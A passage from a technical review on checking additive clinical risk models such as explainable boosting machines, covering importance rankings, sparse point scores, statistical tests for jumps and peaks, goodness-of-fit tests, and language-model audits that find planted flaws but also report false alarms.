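Hegselmann and colleagues defined importance as the average absolute contribution to the log-odds. Suppose a yes-or-no feature applies to a share $p$ of patients and changes their score by $d$. After centring, patients with the feature have a contribution of $(1-p)d$ and the others have $-pd$. The average size of the contribution is therefore

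$$p \cdot (1-p)d + (1-p) \cdot pd = 2p(1-p)d$$

For an effect of 1.5 in 2% of patients, this is only 0.06. Yet if such a feature wrongly lowered the score, a patient whose predicted risk should be 30% would get a prediction of 9%. The next table compares this feature with two others, for invented patients whose risk is otherwise 10%.

| Feature | Average absolute contribution | Largest contribution | ROC-AUC of the feature alone |
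|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score by 1.5 in 2% of patients | 0.06 | 1.47 | 0.508 |
| Raises the score by 0.2 in 50% of patients | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Raises the score by 2.0 in 0.1% of patients | 0.004 | 2.00 | 0.502 |

The dangerous feature in the first row ranks below the common and nearly harmless one on two of the three measures. Sorting by the largest contribution raises its rank, but also puts the feature in the third row at the top, and that feature's effect may be noise because it appears in only one patient in a thousand. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several measures, including the largest contribution and how well a term predicts on its own. A developer could also sort by the largest contribution that affects at least a minimum number of patients.

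The Münster review allows a rough test of the advice on real terms, because Hegselmann and colleagues published all 85 in order of importance and marked the 18 that the team removed. Reading only the first 42 would have taken about two hours and caught 12 of the 18, but five of those 12 were the pairwise terms at the top of the list. Importance was a weak guide to which single-feature curves had faults, since the team removed 7 of the 37 in the first half of the list and 6 of the 43 in the second. The removed curves included the five for clotting time, in places 9, 15, 41, 46 and 54, and the last curve on the list.

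A fault in an unimportant term changes the average prediction less, so it is reasonable to review that term later. But the average does not show which patients the error affects. A small distortion across all patients can have the same importance as a large one that affects only a few.

### What automatic selection removes

When a developer lets an algorithm shrink the model, the algorithm ranks terms in a similar way, but reviewers never see the terms it removes. The Münster developers selected curves partly by their average absolute contribution, which put rare conditions with large effects at a disadvantage. Hegselmann and colleagues note that some known risk factors for readmission, such as route of admission and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, were available but were not in the final model.

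If asthma is dropped because its importance is below the cutoff, the model can still attribute part of asthma's misleadingly low risk to wheezing, as can happen after a refit. Reviewers would have no asthma curve to alert them to the problem. The shorter model would be easier to approve but no safer for patients with asthma. As a precaution, physicians could list features that the algorithm must keep, whatever their importance.

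*Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble, 2023) proposes using the LASSO to shrink EBMs with hundreds or thousands of terms after training. The LASSO gives every term a weight and penalises the sum of the weights' sizes, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and removes those terms. The remaining curves keep their shapes but become taller or flatter. Reviewers should therefore work on the shrunken model, since a curve they had approved earlier could now have a larger effect.

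### Sparse models and point scores

Other researchers build a small model from the start. The most familiar kind in medicine is the point score, which assigns a whole number of points to each range of a feature and converts the total into a risk. It is an additive model whose curves have only a few steps. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that produces such scores with a fixed limit on the number of features. In one of these scores, cancer that has spread adds 10 points, which raises the predicted risk of death from 12.7% to 29.8% for a patient who would otherwise have 50 points.

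The scores were trained on MIMIC-III and also tested on eICU, a collection of records from other hospitals. The table compares them with three scores already in medical use.

| Score | Features | ROC-AUC, MIMIC-III | ROC-AUC, eICU | PR-AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 | 0.361 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.437 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
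| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.433 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.495 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | Not available | 0.871 | 0.487 |

Increasing the number of features from 15 to 40 raised the ROC-AUC by 0.022 on MIMIC-III but by only 0.005 in the other hospitals. Gains became small after about 30 features. For these patients, a score that physicians could read in an hour or two at the Münster pace was nearly as accurate as one with 142 features.

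Zhu and colleagues also count parameters, and report at most 82 for their scores against roughly 1,000 for an EBM. These counts exaggerate the difference for a reviewer, who reads one graph per feature however many steps it has. The point score's advantage is its simpler graphs, but simple graphs can hide evidence as well as noise. The score described above gives everyone over 80 the same points for age, so it could not show the jump in risk at 86 or the drop after 100 that people noticed in the pneumonia model.

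Koike's model from November 2026 applies the same idea to pairwise terms, using 15 components that are each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. Koike argues that the heat maps of an ordinary EBM are too irregular to check against knowledge of the field. On a diabetes dataset with 21 features, the 15 components had a ROC-AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.831 for an EBM that would have 126 terms at the default setting. But logistic regression scored 0.825, so this dataset provides little evidence about the new method's value. The benefit was clearer for bicycle rentals, where features interact strongly. The model's typical error there was 66 rentals, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairwise terms and 49 for one with them.

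Accuracy generally rose with the number of components. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that predict daily visits for asthma attacks among children in coastal Virginia. Models with fewer than 10 terms were less accurate than a simple linear model, and adding terms beyond about 40 of the 83 available improved accuracy less. Zhu's scores levelled off at a similar point, but two datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

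None of these studies tested whether people find more faults in the smaller model. They may not, since in house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a two-feature model predicted its output well but were no better at correcting its mistakes.

Recent work on point scores has focused on what the algorithm optimises. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions a user must answer and searches for the score that ranks people best. Its scores were more accurate than those of the comparison methods on three of four datasets. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) instead trains the score to maximise net benefit, which adds credit for correct alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones. If doctors would accept nine false alarms to catch one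 real case, each false alarm subtracts one-ninth as much as a correct alarm adds.

This fits the score more closely to the decision it will inform, but the algorithm still learns from recorded outcomes. Flagging a patient with asthma who survived because of intensive care would count as a false alarm, so training would favor scores that do not flag that patient.

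## Automated checks: statistical tests and language models as aids to reviewers

Reviewers who don't have time to read every term of a model could use a program to check the terms first. Statistical tests can search each curve for the jumps and reversals that treatment tends to cause. Since 2023, researchers have also asked language models to read the curves and report anything unusual.

### Searching for jumps and peaks

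Lengerich and colleagues wrote two tests for the curves of an EBM, which are rows of steps with edges at $t_1, t_2, t_3$ and so on. The first test looks for jumps. To test the edge $t_j$, the program makes a second version of the curve $f$, in which a straight line replaces the steps between the neighbouring edges $t_{j-1}$ and $t_{j+1}$. It then compares how well the original curve and the straightened curve $\tilde f$ explain which patients died:

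$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

A large positive $T$ means the recorded deaths are much more likely under the curve with the jump. For example, suppose 10% of 1,000 patients just below an edge died, and 14% of 1,000 patients just above it. The stepped curve predicts 10% and 14%, while the straight line predicts averages of about 11% and 13%. $T$ is then 0.96, so the deaths are only 2.6 times as likely with the jump. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the deaths would be more than 10,000 times as likely. A modest jump among many patients can therefore rank above a large one among a few outliers.

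The paper also gives a shortcut for $T$ that adds or subtracts each patient's change in log-odds. In a logistic model the result does not equal the difference in log-likelihood, so anyone reusing the test should calculate the full expression.

The second test looks for places where a curve changes direction. If $y_j$ is the height of the curve at edge $j$, the slope there is (after correcting a misprint in the paper)

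$$s_j = \frac{y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}$$

The program keeps only the sign of each slope and applies changepoint detection, which finds where the pattern in a sequence changes. One minus among many pluses is probably noise, but a long run of pluses followed by a long run of minuses marks a peak.

In the pneumonia data, risk falls as creatinine rises to about 1 mg/dL, then rises until about 3.5 and falls again. The dip near 1 is the healthy range. Most measurements have a healthy range, so a program that reported every dip would mostly report normal physiology. The peak near 3.5 is suspicious because kidney failure keeps getting worse beyond it. APACHE II and SOFA, two scores of illness severity in intensive care, also have a threshold at 3.5, so treatment plausibly changes there. Lengerich and colleagues therefore keep only the peaks.

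This filter can discard a real fault. Suppose staff skip a blood test for patients close to death, and the database records the missing result as zero. The curve would start high, fall and then rise, which is the same shape a healthy range produces.

The tests can also raise false alarms. The jump test is biased towards finding a jump if the analyst runs it on the training patients, because the software fitted the steps to those patients' outcomes and does not refit the straight line. Testing many edges also produces false alarms. A model with 20 curves of 200 edges each has 4,000 places to test, so a 5% error rate would produce 200 of them. Lengerich and colleagues use bootstrap samples to put confidence intervals around both tests, but they describe no correction for the number of edges. They also do not report how many jumps and peaks the tests flagged in total, or how many of these a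 clinician would consider faults.

Better error bars could help a reviewer dismiss a peak that is only noise. Fang and colleagues consider the usual bootstrap intervals for EBMs to be only heuristically justified, and prove that their own intervals are valid in large samples. But the proof assumes a limit on how steep the true curve can be, so it doesn't cover curves with a real jump at a treatment threshold.

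### Faults without a jump or a peak

Neither test can find a yes/no feature whose effect is reversed. Asthma, for example, has only two values, so its graph has a single step, with no neighbouring edges to draw a line between and no second slope to compare with the first. Lengerich and colleagues report the low risks for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain separately from the search. The tests also miss a curve that runs the wrong way along its whole length, or one that treatment has made half as steep.

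A simpler program can compare the direction of each effect with a list of expected directions. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* includes a script that does this for ten established risk factors in stroke. The script found all eight effects that the researchers had reversed. But it can check only the features on its list, so it would catch a reversed effect for asthma only if someone had already thought to list asthma as a danger. It would also fail to flag an effect that has the right direction but is far too small.

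### Why a confounded curve passes a test of fit

Goodness-of-fit tests compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, define the misfit for a patient with features $x$ as

$$g(x) = \frac{\pi(x) - p(x)}{p(x)\,[1 - p(x)]}$$

where $p$ is the predicted risk and $\pi$ is the true risk. Their procedure splits the misfit into four parts and recommends a repair for each. If the overall risk is wrong, the developer changes the baseline. If the predictions are too extreme, or their relation to the observed risk is curved, the developer rescales them. The last part is misfit among patients who have the same predicted risk but different features, and only a revision of the model can remove it. Older tests that group patients by predicted risk often miss this last part. In simulations with 1,000 new patients,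 the procedure detected it in 96–100% of datasets, compared with 46–58% for the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

The "true risk" in this formula is the risk under the care that the patients received, so a curve that reproduces confounding by treatment has no misfit. The table uses the invented pneumonia condition from earlier, which has a recorded risk of 7.4% and an untreated risk of 20%. The last column shows how many new patients with the condition a test would need to have an 80% chance of rejecting each model, calculated with a formula from the paper.

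| Model | Predicted risk | Misfit | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 0 | No number is enough |
| Term deleted | 9.6% | −0.25 | About 1,400 |
| Term and baseline corrected | 20% | −0.79 | About 80 |

Like held-out accuracy, the test penalises the most useful model most. The recommended repair would then be to move the predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, which would restore the original fault.

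Tests of fit are better suited to finding shapes that a model has missed. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory, 2026) presents DeepGOF-1, a test that shows where the predictions fail. It sorts patients into a grid of 36 cells by their rank on the two features with the strongest effects. In each cell, it subtracts the predicted number of deaths from the actual number and divides the difference by the standard deviation expected from chance. For example, if 40 of 250 patients in a cell died and the model gave each a 10% risk, the result would be (40 − 25) / 4.7, or about 3.2. A small neural network then scores the whole grid, and simulated outcomes show how often chance alone would produce such a score.

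The test rejected a linear model on the records of 8,873 hospital patients. The map showed that risk rises at both low and high values of blood pressure and breathing rate. An EBM would probably have learned these shapes already, so the test would be more useful to its reviewers after an edit. If they had straightened a real bend, the map for new patients might show the damage. But a misfit is expected after a correction for treatment. The test can also miss errors that cancel within a cell, and by default it maps only two features.

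### How a language model reads the curves

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to review an EBM trained on the pneumonia data. Each curve in an EBM is a series of steps, so their software can write it out exactly as a list of intervals, each with a score and error bounds. For ages 18 to 50.5, for example, the score is −0.467, with bounds of −0.727 and −0.207.

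The text of the whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so the software sent one curve at a time, with instructions to point out anything abnormal and summarise the curve. The software then sent all the summaries together in a request for a ranked list of surprises.

The list contained heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium. GPT-4 noted that the risk falls when creatinine exceeds about 5 mg/dL, and suggested that there were few such patients or that they received more aggressive care. A clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful. Other items were less helpful. For example, GPT-4 called it surprising that risk falls as blood pressure rises, although low pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. The list also omitted asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain, the three reversed features that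 people had found in the same data.

One of the paper's examples also shows that a fluent but wrong answer can pass review. When asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found the right score, +0.29, and converted it to a 57.2% probability of death. Lengerich and colleagues describe the answer as correct, but it leaves out the baseline. Adding the baseline of −2.20 from the 2015 pneumonia model would give a total of −1.91 and a risk of about 13%.

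Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested language models' basic skills on 31 curves from six datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, while the older GPT-3.5 read only 3. GPT-4 also found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves (those that only rise or only fall), but also classed 9 of 50 other curves as monotone. Most of the nine were almost monotone, so the errors look minor, but a reviewer may need to know about a small reversal at one end of a curve.

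How the software presents a curve also matters. Lengerich's team found that GPT-4 gave somewhat different answers when they shifted a curve up or down, although the shift changes no prediction if another term offsets it. When a curve crossed zero, GPT-4 tended to describe which values add or subtract risk and to neglect the curve's shape. The team had seen the same habit in people who were new to these graphs. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design new models that a language model could read as printed text and use to answer questions about predictions. Their tests measure whether the language model understands the fitted model, but not whether it can find a clinical fault in it.

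### Reading or remembering

The pneumonia records have never been public, but papers about them have been published, and GPT-4 may have learned from those papers. This danger is real, because GPT-3.5 listed five "surprises" about pneumonia patients, including a lower death rate among smokers, when the researchers had given it no model. GPT-4 replied to the same request that it had no graphs to interpret.

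Simple recitation of known results does not explain GPT-4's list of surprises well. The list omits asthma, the most famous finding from these data, but includes the fall in risk at high creatinine, which the 2015 paper does not mention. Some recall is necessary, because a reviewer must know what creatinine means to call a falling creatinine curve surprising. Recall becomes a problem when the language model bases its answer on a remembered result instead of the curve it was given.

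Altering a familiar model tests more directly whether a language model describes the model it is given or repeats what it learned in training. Bordt and colleagues swapped men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival, as the altered model implied, and called this counterintuitive. The researchers also inverted a model that identifies the flower *Iris setosa*, which has short, narrow petals. GPT-4 correctly described the inverted curves, on which longer and wider petals made setosa more likely, but did not point out in its published answer that this is wrong. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for asthma, in which the altered term would raise the risk and a language model that still reported a lower risk would be repeating its training.

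### Planted flaws and false alarms

By 2026, researchers could test a much stronger language model on faults they had planted. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models, two of each kind in the table below. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy lowered the predicted log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an artificial step of 1.0 in a curve.

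GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send made-up patients to the model being audited and examine its predictions, but it did not receive the curves as text. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

| Kind of model | Audits that found the planted flaw | Problems reported per audit, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| Neural network | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |
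| Gradient-boosted trees | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |

The detection rate is impressive, but the reports on EBMs were long because these models consist of steps and GPT-6 Astra listed many of them. To pass the researchers' check, a reported step or subgroup effect had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds. Across all models, 60% of the checkable reports failed, and most of these described something real but smaller. Another 15% described patterns that the researchers could not find in the model.

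When a model had a planted flaw, that flaw almost always came first in the list. But a reviewer does not know in advance whether a model has a serious flaw, and 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models also listed problems. In 11 of those 21, the researchers could not find the first listed problem in the model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had a similar difficulty with small radiotherapy networks in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only 2 of 5 healthy ones.

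The time saved may therefore be modest for a small model. The EBMs in the stroke study had at most 35 terms, which would take about an hour and 40 minutes to review at the Münster team's pace. Examining 22 reported problems at the same pace would take about an hour.

GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, but it missed it in all three audits of the model containing it. The flaw was the smallest reversal, which changed an effect from +0.29 to −0.29. The real effects of asthma and chronic lung disease in the pneumonia data are even smaller, at −0.22 and −0.20. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of fault it had not been told about.

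The researchers added the flaws after training, whereas confounding by treatment enters a model through its data. An unaltered model could contain such a fault, but the study could not credit an audit for finding it. The closest test of a fault learned from data is the same researchers' earlier study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026). They trained a neural network on records that omitted many deaths among older women who farmed, and GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six audits in which it could run calculations.

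However, that task was to find groups whose risk differed from what their separate characteristics implied. A misleading asthma term would not qualify, because asthma is one of those characteristics.

A surprising pattern that a model really contains is not necessarily a medical discovery. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. Even a relationship that holds in later patients could reflect a treatment that both groups received.

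As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a language model's misses and false alarms with those of clinicians reviewing the same additive model. It is therefore unknown whether a language model could replace any part of a clinical review.

GPT-4 can suggest places for reviewers to look. The stroke researchers recommend that a program check each problem it reports against the additive model before a person reads it, which would remove reports of patterns that are not there. The program could confirm that risk falls at high creatinine, but it could not determine whether dialysis caused the fall. Reviewers would still have to check the histogram and any treatment records to choose between GPT-4's two explanations.
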